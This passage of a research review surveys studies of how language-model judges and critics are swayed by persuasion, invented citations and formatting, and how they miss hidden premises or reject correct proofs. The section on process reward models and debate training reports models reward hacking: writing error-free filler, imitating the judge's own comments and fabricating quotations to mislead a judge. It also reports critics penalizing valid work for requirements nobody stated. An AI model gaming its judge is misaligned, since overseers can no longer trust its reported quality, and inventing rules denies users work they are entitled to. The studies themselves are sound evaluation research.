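|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept both wrong and correct answers. The criterion moved toward acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, while the average d' rose by less than 0.1, which is within the margin of error. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a test that reported only accuracy would have shown almost none of this shift.

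Persuasive arguments had no more effect than plain justifications. Three models rated how rhetorical each argument was, and across the 41 techniques those ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections. Empty text formatted as an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The judges evidently responded more to relevant support for the answer than to tone.

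On average, the judges could answer only 52.1% of the questions correctly themselves, and a judge that doesn't know the answer has some reason to rely on an explanation. But when Cai and colleagues tried 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive arguments for deliberately wrong answers still lowered the rejection rate from 84% to 77%. This set had no plain justifications for comparison, so the drop may come from having any explanation at all rather than from persuasive wording. The effect can also go the other way. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers in the main test when they saw an explanation, and Chen and colleagues' restaurant auditors became stricter when they read more detailed accounts.

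Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, studied how showing judges the reasoning behind an answer affects their verdicts. The judges had to give a verdict without first reasoning themselves. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. When Qwen3-8B also served as the judge, its miss rate rose from 50% on answers alone to 86% on answers with their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's miss rate instead fell from 29% to 8%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 44%. Its accuracy improved from 75.8% to 84.0%, but mainly because most of the answers were wrong, which favors a strict judge. Its d' fell from about 1.9 to 1.6, so the reasoning did not help it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

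Every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers when shown reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a larger model, than when shown no reasoning.

Tu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning with four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers without these sentences, 18.4% when they came at the start and 39.2% when they came at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% when they came at the start, although 44.8% of the answers in this test were correct, so it must have rejected nearly all the correct ones. Clumsy writing can therefore cause false alarms, just as fluent writing can cause misses. However, a judge might take a sudden remark about the Earth's orbit as a sign that the writer was confused, not just clumsy.

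Better presentation doesn't necessarily help readers find errors either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that rewriting model explanations as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language didn't make errors easier for raters to spot.

### Confidence, authority and formatting

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested the three features separately, with 500 pairs of answers for each. A judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and had to choose the correct one. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite both answers in each pair, making the wrong one more impressive and the right one less so:

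- **Confidence.** The wrong answer sounds certain, and the right one sounds hesitant.
- **Authority.** The wrong answer cites an invented study or institution, and the right one has no source.
- **Formatting.** The wrong answer has headings, typeset equations and a boxed result, and the right one is plain text.

The confidence and authority pairs came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, such as whether hair and nails grow after death. Most items are therefore short factual answers. Only the formatting pairs, which are solutions to school word problems, contain reasoning steps. The table gives each judge's accuracy with ordinary instructions, with a warning about the bias being tested, and after the judge reviewed its own verdict for that bias.

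| Judge | Feature | Ordinary instructions | With a warning | After self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Confidence | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| | Authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| | Formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Confidence | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| | Authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| | Formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Confidence | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
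| | Authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| | Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

Confident wording and tidy formatting rarely led these judges to the wrong answer. Invented authority misled them much more often, and on those pairs Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, did no better than chance. The confidence and authority pairs came from the same set of questions, so harder questions probably don't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that a citation, unlike an emphatic tone, adds something the judge can't check.

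Yin and colleagues did not report accuracy on the original pairs, so we can't tell how many of the errors the rewriting caused. Some of the authority items are also disputable. In one, the question is what link Andrew Wakefield's retracted *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The answer marked wrong is that the paper documented a link with vaccination, which is roughly what the paper claimed, and the answer marked right is that there is no link. Claude recognized that the research was fraudulent but still chose the answer marked wrong, because it addressed the question more directly.

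The warning raised accuracy on the authority pairs by about 12 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b and by 24 for Gemma 4. Of the 106 pairs that Claude originally got wrong, it got 62 right with the warning and 28 right with self-review. The warning slightly lowered all three judges' accuracy on formatting.

The design may make the warning look more effective than it is. The citation was always in the wrong answer, and the warning told the judge that citations don't make an answer correct and that a casual answer may be right. A judge that always chose the answer without a citation would score 100%. A test of whether the warning improves judgment would also need citations in correct answers.

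Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, added invented citations sometimes to the better answer and sometimes to the worse one. They mainly tested typed decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The typical model chose the better of two answers 66% of the time. This rose to 81% when the worse answer had a citation and fell to 41% when the better one did. The models distrusted the citations, and this looked like good judgment when only the worse answer had one.

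Lukassen and colleagues also tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found a similar bias when the better answer had the citation. These results seem to contradict those for Claude Opus 4.6, but in Yin and colleagues' pairs, the right answer had also been made to sound unsure, and the wrong one was often a common belief. Distrust of these citations is also not clearly a bias, because all of them were invented and some were implausible.

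Emotional tone had the largest effect. When Lukassen and colleagues had the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. But both answers reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, an advantage the emotional rewrite may have removed.

### Higher scores and accepted errors

Sentences addressed to the judge can also be persuasive. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write incorrect solutions to problems from six mathematics sets. Without changing the mathematics, they then added seven kinds of sentences, including claims that most people agree or that an expert approves, flattery, and appeals to the judge's sympathy or earlier decisions. Fourteen language models, none of them reasoning models, scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

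The largest increase in the average score of the incorrect solutions was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, when GPT-3.5 Turbo scored solutions that appealed to its earlier judgments. GPT-4o was harder to influence, and claims that most people agreed with a solution lowered its scores on all six sets. Hwang and colleagues counted any increase as a successful attack and averaged each technique's effect over only the successful cases, which overstates the typical effect.

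A higher score doesn't always mean that a judge accepted an error. An average increase of 0.31 points could mean that 31 solutions in 100 gained one point each, or that about six went from 0 to 5. If a solution needs 4 points to pass, those two cases could lead to very different numbers of accepted errors. The judges were also lenient before any persuasion, since GPT-3.5 Turbo already gave these incorrect solutions an average of about 4 out of 5. Hwang and colleagues did not add the persuasive sentences to correct solutions, so the results don't show whether the judges became more lenient in general.

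In a smaller test, Hwang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to choose between two solutions. The first won 36% of the comparisons without persuasion and up to 42% with it. Telling the model to ignore persuasion reduced the bias for some persuasion techniques but not others. Asking it to explain its reasoning before scoring tended to make the bias worse, because the model repeated the persuasive claims in its justification.

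### Evidence on reasoning models

The evidence is mixed on whether models trained to reason resist persuasion better than a small model that is only instructed to explain itself. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), judges that reason first are better at ignoring the length and order of answers. But in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one set of human preferences fell from 73% to 37% when the prompt falsely claimed that most people favored the wrong answer. Reasoning models resisted such claims better on factual questions.

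Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, found a similar split among 17 models, including o1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. In one test, they placed a phrase such as "let me think" between two answers, the second of which was always wrong. Standard models kept their original choice about 10% more often than reasoning models. In another test, they added an argument for the wrong answer. Reasoning models did better than standard ones on factual questions but worse on human preferences, where there is often no definite answer for a model to work out.

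These cues accompany answers, but critics have to judge the steps inside a solution. The closest evidence on steps comes from *C2-Faith* (2026), where the altered steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted tended to contain procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute", while those it caught more often contained fractions, roots and sums. This doesn't show that the wording misled o4-mini, because a step without a formula also gives a critic less to check.

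In PRMBench, the commercial models caught confident false statements about as often as ordinary ones, which suggests that confident wording alone makes little difference, although the two classes contain different errors. In VAIR, most critics also caught most of the circular solutions written in confident academic prose, but GPT-6 Astra accepted one that relied on invented principles.

No published study appears to have tested reasoning-model critics on the same sound and flawed steps in both plain and confident wording. My guess, based on related results, is that tone has little effect on a strong critic that can check the content, and that claims it can't check, such as invented sources in a proof, are a greater risk.

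### Style and process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how wording affects process reward models. Some of its changes to step-by-step solutions from ProcessBench affected only the wording, while others damaged the reasoning or separated it from its question. The table gives the average change in a solution's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two 7-billion-parameter models.

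| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Wording had little effect on either model's scores, both on average and for individual solutions. Damaged reasoning had very uneven effects. Both models detected when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, but the Skywork model barely lowered its scores for false assumptions.

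Part of this difference comes from what the two models measure. The Qwen model is meant to find the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest step score. The Skywork model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and they used its score at the last step. A false assumption that the rest of the solution never uses may leave that chance unchanged. The results for unrelated questions are less clear. The researchers describe Skywork as better at noticing them, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

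Tiwari and colleagues then used process reward models to train a small language model, with the scores as its only reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy on the competition problems used for training stayed below 4%. Training raised the average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from style. The rest remained after rephrasing, but it can't reflect much improvement in mathematics, since accuracy had hardly changed.

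Training with the Qwen process reward model failed in a different way. The language model learned to write a single introductory sentence with no mathematics, which contained no error and earned a reward of 1.0.

Style can earn this much reward even though rewording had almost no effect in the first test, which used ordinary rewording and larger models. Training tries a huge number of solutions and reinforces whatever scores well, so it can find unusual wording that random rephrasing would almost never produce. The 43% figure comes from a single pair of small models, and the share could be very different for others.

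### Long critiques and emphatic bluffs

Training can also teach a model to write critiques that mislead a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to argue against its own solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both the solution and the critique and judged whether the final answer was correct. The solver received a higher reward when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic when the judge rejected it.

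In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the opponent won on almost every problem. The team attributes this to the judge's preference for longer text, which caused false alarms because the judge rejected correct solutions too. Lukassen and colleagues found that the five recent language models they tested mark padded answers down, so the same tactic might not work on them, although the opponent could learn to exploit another weakness during training.

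With each critique limited to 50 to 150 words, debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% for training with the judge but no opponent and 77.3% for training on the true answers. More importantly, the solver trained without an opponent learned later in training to use authoritative language and include comments made to look like the judge's own, and accuracy declined as the judge accepted more wrong answers. With an opponent, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

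At the 150-word limit, the opponent still used bold and emphatic language to win and sometimes dominated, although the solver's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The opponent then made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, often in bold or capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. A reply from the solver made the judge's decisions more reliable. The emphasis and the false accusations came together, so this experiment can't show how much each contributed.

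However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limits sometimes kept the opponent from arguing clearly enough to help the judge.

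## Hidden assumptions, false citations and errors in long arguments

A critic can recheck a wrong calculation because everything it needs is on the page. If a solution to the car problem gives d/60 + d/40 = d/25, the critic can add the fractions and get d/24. The solution that averages 60 and 40 can't be checked this way, because its error is an unstated assumption that the car spends equal times at the two speeds. To catch this error, a critic has to work out what the step assumes and then notice that the problem doesn't supply it.

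A theorem used outside its conditions is just as hard to spot. The extreme value theorem guarantees that a continuous function has a largest value on any finite interval that includes both endpoints. A solution might apply it to f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where there is no largest value because x can get as close to 1 as we like without reaching it. Yet the theorem is real, the function is continuous, and the sentence reads as it would in a sound proof. Kong and colleagues call this theorem misapplication. Their definition also covers failing to check the conditions, so a proof can contain the error even if every statement in it is true.

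Identifying an invented reference requires knowledge of the literature or a way to look the reference up, because nothing in the text shows that it is invented. Kim and colleagues' critics, which had no database to consult, did worst on fake citations that a language model had written.

### Premises passed off as common knowledge

Model-written proofs sometimes rest on a claim that they neither prove nor cite. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call this "premise smuggling". They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems that came up in mathematicians' own research and had no public answers. All eight proofs failed, and each depended on at least one unsupported claim. They could not confirm that any of the citations were invented.

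One of the questions is whether a random field in three dimensions and the same field shifted by a fixed function give zero probability to the same events; they do not. Gemini began one of its proofs by claiming that the original field gives zero probability to the same events as a simpler, Gaussian field, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it. A critic that checks only whether each step follows from the one before will miss the error.

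Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asks a model whether the proof relies on the flagged claim without support. All five claims that the tool confirmed were real cases, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The other four used no such phrases, and one of them applied a real formula to a problem whose central feature was an extra factor that the formula doesn't allow for. The sample is tiny and the labels come from the researchers' own reading, but the results suggest that such phrases can help a critic find an unsupported premise, and that misuse of a real theorem is harder to find when they are absent.

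Critics may accept misapplied theorems because such theorems usually look relevant. In *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge whether a lemma, a smaller result used within a proof, would help to prove a given statement. One model trained on ordinary examples scored 93.2% on ordinary test items but 19.1% on items where a slight edit to the statement had made the lemma inapplicable. Adding such edited items to the training raised the score on edited items to 87.8% and lowered the score on ordinary ones to 88.2%. The first version had evidently learned to recognize a relevant lemma without checking its conditions.

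These models are small and old, but recent ones also have trouble when a slight change undermines an argument. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,858 pairs of plans for machine learning experiments. One plan in each pair follows a published paper. The other typically changes about 2% of the text so that the experiment no longer supports its claim. In 7.8% of the pairs, the altered plan relies on a theorem whose conditions it no longer meets. Claude Opus 5 chose the sound plan in more than 85% of comparisons when it saw both. When it scored each plan separately, as a critic normally has to, it gave the sound plan the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it scored the plans separately.

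Ebadian and colleagues also read the models' reasons for choosing flawed plans. The models often named the flaw and then excused it as standard practice, or preferred the flawed plan because it gave more detail. Some of these choices may be reasonable, since human reviewers' verdicts suggest that about 14% of the pairs don't contain a clear flaw.

A prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tells the critic to check a cited theorem's conditions one at a time and report an error if it can't confirm them all.

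### Errors made by leaving something out

A deleted sentence gives a critic even less to check than a misused theorem does. Critics did poorly on missing steps in VAIR, and they show the same weakness outside mathematics. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) tested critics that compare AI-written clinical notes with the transcript of the consultation. The notes came in pairs that differed by one error, either a removed fact or an added or altered one. Across eight critic designs, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed, which is little better than guessing.

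The critics did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. Another caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both have a d' of about 1.2, so they differ mainly in how readily they flag a note. This works because the transcript contains everything that should be in the note. A critic of a mathematical proof has no such record and has to work out which premises the writer should have stated.

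In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models struggled to identify what was missing from a shortened document even when they could also see the full original. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved their results substantially, which fits the idea that models have trouble attending to text that isn't there.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, more than any other system, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration information and the statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission. However, a paper without those statements may still describe a sound study. Litvak turned to deletions because the first set of errors had been too easy to catch. The study did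 not measure false alarms.

Naming the assumption to look for can help. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted 11 flaws, one at a time, in a short made-up study of an environmental policy. Such studies compare places with and without the policy, and their conclusions depend on assumptions, for example that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. GPT-4o caught nine flaws when it judged all the assumptions together and all 11 when it judged them one by one, with no false alarms on the sound version. A third system, which first searched the study for relevant passages, caught eight. The three it missed were all deletions, for which it found no passage to judge and answered "unknown".

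### Making every change visible

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, try to bring hidden premises into view by changing what the critic reads. One model answers a question in ordinary prose. Another rewrites the answer as a series of states, each a short list of what the solution has established and what it still has to find. Every move from one state to the next needs a license, which can be a citation of a known result, a computation or a fact given in the problem. The rule is

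Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L_τ(eᵢ; Sᵢ₋₁, P).

Here Δ is the set of all changes between one state and the next, P is the problem, eᵢ is the evidence for the step, τ is the type of license, and L_τ is the set of changes that the evidence justifies. The evidence must therefore justify every change, including any new assumption, not just the conclusion.

For the car problem, the initial state would contain the two speeds and the line "average speed = ?". The flawed solution replaces the question mark with (60 + 40)/2 and cites the rule that the average speed is the mean of two speeds if the car drives for equal times at each. The initial state doesn't include equal times. If the rewriting model adds them as a new line, that line needs its own justification, which the problem doesn't provide. If the model leaves them out, the cited rule doesn't cover the change. Either way, a critic can reject the step by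 comparing two short lists.

Separate language-model judges check the steps. They recompute calculations, confirm that cited results exist and apply, and compare given facts with the problem. Another judge checks the initial state for misreadings, and a filter overrides a rejection if all the objections are pedantic. If a solution fails, the system attempts a limited number of repairs. It finally certifies or declines the answer.

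Saldivar and Slivinski split the probability of missing an error into two parts:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses | exposed).

An error is exposed if a perfect judge would reject it as written. Suppose that ordinary prose fails to expose 30% of errors and that a judge misses 10% of the rest. The judge then misses 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37% of all errors, and even a perfect judge would miss 30%. If rewriting the argument cut the unexposed share to 5%, the imperfect judge would miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%.

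On this account, rewriting should help with hidden premises and invented citations. It should not help with arithmetic errors, because a wrong number is just as visible in prose, or with misapplied theorems, because the judge must still decide whether the theorem's conditions hold. Any system of this kind would miss some errors, such as a solution that misreads "at most" as "at least" from the start, or a word whose meaning changes over several steps that each look acceptable.

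Saldivar and Slivinski tested the prediction on 95 machine-written proofs from 15 fields, each with one planted error. They compared Theoria's judges with a judge that read the whole proof at once. Both approaches used GPT-5.5 with web search.

| Planted error | Caught by the whole-proof judge | Caught by Theoria's judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 29 of 32 (90.6%) |
| Invented citation | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
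| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 (92.9%) | 13 of 14 (92.9%) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 (100%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 (95.0%) | 19 of 20 (95.0%) |
| All errors | 79 of 95 (83.2%) | 90 of 95 (94.7%) |

Theoria's judges caught 12 errors that the whole-proof judge missed, and the whole-proof judge caught one that they missed. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split this lopsided about three times in a thousand. Hidden premises account for nine of the net 11 extra catches. In a smaller test with 24 handmade errors, Theoria caught all 24 and the whole-proof judge caught 22, missing two hidden premises.

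The test was much weaker for the other half of the prediction, that some classes would show no gap. The whole-proof judge caught 41 of the 43 proofs with arithmetic errors, circular reasoning or misapplied theorems, so Theoria could have caught at most two more. A set of harder misapplied theorems might have shown a difference. The two extra invented citations are also too few to support a conclusion.

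The test also does not isolate the effect of rewriting, because Theoria did more checking. Its judges examined each step separately, while the whole-proof judge assessed each proof once. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts. The researchers measured only total misses, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from exposing errors and how much from judging them better. The two effects are also hard to separate, because a good enough judge would reject the averaged speeds in prose as well. Finally, the model that rewrites a proof could add a missing premise with a sound justification and give the judges a better proof than the original, much as critics filled in skipped steps in VAIR.

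Saldivar and Slivinski are independent researchers who built the system and designed both the test and the judge they compared it with. Machine-made errors may not resemble real ones, and the set contained only 15 sound proofs, too few to measure false alarms. Even a critic that accepted all 15 could still wrongly reject close to 20% of sound proofs in general.

Theoria's results on real answers are less favorable. A model with web search answered 185 expert-written questions, and Theoria certified 105 of the answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. When two whole-answer judges each picked the 105 answers they were most confident in, 97 and 98 matched. One of these judges, when allowed to abstain, passed 148 answers, 134 of them correct, so Theoria let through five fewer wrong answers but also 38 fewer correct ones. This test scored only the final answer, so a judge could do well without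 noticing any hidden premise. The systems failed on largely different questions, so they might work better together.

### Errors in long papers

In a research paper, the statement that exposes an error may be many pages away from it. *FLAWS* tests whether critics can find such errors. It started with 13,000 errors that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro planted in machine learning papers. It removed those that the planting model considered too easy, then those that the same model found when it reread the altered paper knowing that it contained an error. It kept one error per paper for each planting model, which left 713 altered papers.

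A critic reads the whole paper and returns up to ten suspect passages, the most serious first. It gets credit if any of them matches the altered text or another passage that the error undermines. The table shows how often each critic succeeded.

| Critic | First passage | First three | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
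| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 leads partly because it made more guesses. It usually returned nine passages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro returned four. The rates also understate how well these models would do on ordinary errors, because the set includes only errors that the model that inserted them had failed to find. GPT-5 found 44.0% of the errors Gemini inserted and 30.9% of those it inserted itself. FLAWS contains no unaltered papers, so it can't be used to measure how often the critics would flag sound ones.

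One of the altered papers studies reviewers who collude to review one another's submissions. In the original, a conference scores each match between reviewer and paper, and a reviewer's bid for a paper doubles the score. In the altered version, a bid adds a fixed 0.1. At the average text similarity in one of the paper's datasets, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 in the original but only to 0.36 in the altered version. The new formula looks reasonable by itself, but the paper also claims that colluders get assigned up to 30% of the papers they target, which is much harder to believe if bids matter so little. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned four passages, none relevant. Grok 4 listed the altered sentence sixth and received credit for it, although a model that compared the quotation with the planted error rejected the match. A critic can therefore get credit in FLAWS for quoting the right sentence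 without understanding what is wrong with it.

Researchers checked 59 errors planted by each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be genuine. The automatic scoring agreed with human readers in 246 of 253 cases, so faulty labels and scoring explain little of the low success rate.

Newer models do better, though on different papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields when it read each paper in one go, and 71.6% when a system gave it the paper in passages and kept a running summary of definitions and claims. The gain depended on the kind of error.

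| Planted error | Whole paper at once | In passages, with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Altered symbol or number in an equation | 45.8% | 47.3% |

The altered equations were the hardest errors to catch, even though a critic could in principle check many of them by calculation. A short solution may have only one calculation to redo, but a paper can contain hundreds of equations. The critics in this test ran without extended reasoning, so they probably accepted most equations without reworking them. A running summary can remind a critic of an earlier definition, but it won't make the critic redo the algebra. Some of the apparent misses may also be labeling mistakes, because changed numbers were among the edits that most often turned out not to be real errors.

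None of these tests varies length alone, and research papers are also harder to understand than school problems. Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* that errors refined against frontier critics go undetected more often in research-level mathematics than in Olympiad problems, and that more reasoning effort catches at most about half of those missed.

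## Rejecting correct but unusual steps

To show whether a critic's objections are justified, a test must include correct work as well as flawed work, ideally with some that takes an unusual approach. Here is another correct solution to the car problem: "Each kilometer takes 1 minute on the way out and 1.5 minutes on the way back. So 2 km take 2.5 minutes, which is 48 km/h."

The solution doesn't include the length of the road or the total travel time. A critic that solved the problem with a road of d km may mark the solution down for omitting them. Another may demand a routine proof that one kilometer can stand for the whole road. A critic that reads "average speed" as average velocity will reject 48, because a car that ends where it started has an average velocity of zero. A critic may also complain that the solution leaves out the time needed to turn the car around, although turning isn't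 part of the question.

### Where false alarms come from

Models have trouble judging an approach that they couldn't carry out themselves. *RefGrader* (2025), in which language models graded competition proofs from 0 to 7, reports that a model that can solve a problem one way may still be unable to give fair partial credit to a solution that tries a different approach. Grading improved substantially when the system had several reference solutions.

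Automatic graders can also mark down a sound proof because its presentation is untidy. Language models often make a failed attempt and then start again, and the grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) counted the abandoned attempts as part of the proof. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrote incorrect equations about divisors before restarting and producing a valid classification. Human graders judge the final argument in such cases, but the automatic grader gave scores near zero. In a geometry proof with a valid approach, one mislabeled point led the grader to treat all the later relations as unjustified. It also marked down geometry proofs for not stating a routine equality of angles.

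Differences in convention are another common reason that critics reject correct steps. *Theorist Toolbox* lists them among the usual false alarms of an AI critic, along with demands for more generality than the result needs. Sun's critic made a similar mistake when it rejected a valid proof because a matrix could have zeros on its diagonal, which specialists assume it does not.

Some critics enforce rules that nobody set. Mahmud found that critics reviewing Verilog code faulted correct designs for breaking requirements that the specification never stated. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined programs that an AI model had written to check the work of AI agents. Sixteen of these programs wrongly failed valid solutions 119 times. Some refused answers in a form that the task allowed, and others penalized tool calls that the user had authorized. Half had passed their own trial runs, but only on solutions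 that happened to satisfy the unjustified rule. The researchers chose these programs to explain known failures, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

A critic may also penalize a solution for not meeting an impossible requirement. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how models grade university-level proofs, required a proof that such a tree is unique exactly when two given properties hold. The claim is false because only one of the properties is necessary, which a solver showed with a valid counterexample. The judges accepted the mathematics, and one judge called the solver's insight superior to the flawed problem, but they still took marks off because the solution didn't prove the stated claim. On an algebra problem whose statement was also false, the judges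 accepted supposed proofs that human graders had scored 0.

### A test on 888 difficult proofs

The most detailed evidence on both kinds of mistake comes from AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026. They took problems from university examinations, doctoral qualifying examinations, a student mathematics contest and textbooks, and had several leading models write proofs. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, then checked each proof several times. The researchers measured how much its verdicts varied by their entropy. If the checker accepts a proof in a share q of its attempts, the entropy is

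H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

The entropy of the checker's verdicts on a proof is 0 when they are all the same and 1 when they split evenly. A proof that the checker accepts six times out of eight has an entropy of 0.81. The team kept the proofs with high entropy, so the error rates on both sound and flawed proofs are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs.

Experts with doctoral-level training then judged the 888 remaining proofs and marked the errors. They could see model-written assessments but were told not to trust them by default. Eleven critics each judged every proof four times without a reference solution. The table shows seven of the critics, with GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

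| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1 with right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 68.9 | 43.0% | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9 | 50.8% | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% | 55.2 |
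| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 32.0% | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0% | 51.0 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two rates in the table, a and b. It equals 2ab / (a + b) and stays close to the smaller rate. Claude Opus 4.8 has a simple average of 67.2 but a balanced F1 of 54.4. A critic that accepts everything has an average of 50 and a balanced F1 of 0. The score therefore favors critics that make both kinds of mistake equally often, regardless of how serious each kind is.

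Most of the critics, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, differ mainly in strictness. Ten of the eleven have similar sensitivity, with a d' between 1.2 and 1.5, while GPT-5.2 has a d' of 0.8. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, a stricter threshold would bring Claude Opus 4.8 to a balanced F1 of about 77, slightly above GPT-5.5. But nobody has shown that a prompt can move a critic's threshold that precisely.

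The last two columns count a rejection only when the critic gave the right reason. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each critic's explanation with the experts' notes to check whether the critic had pointed to the same step, for essentially the same reason, and whether the proof's text supported the complaint. Its assessments matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time. Under this scoring, balanced F1 fell by 9 points on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved just ahead of GPT-5.5. The stricter critics lost more because a critic that objects often will sometimes reject an invalid proof over a harmless detail.

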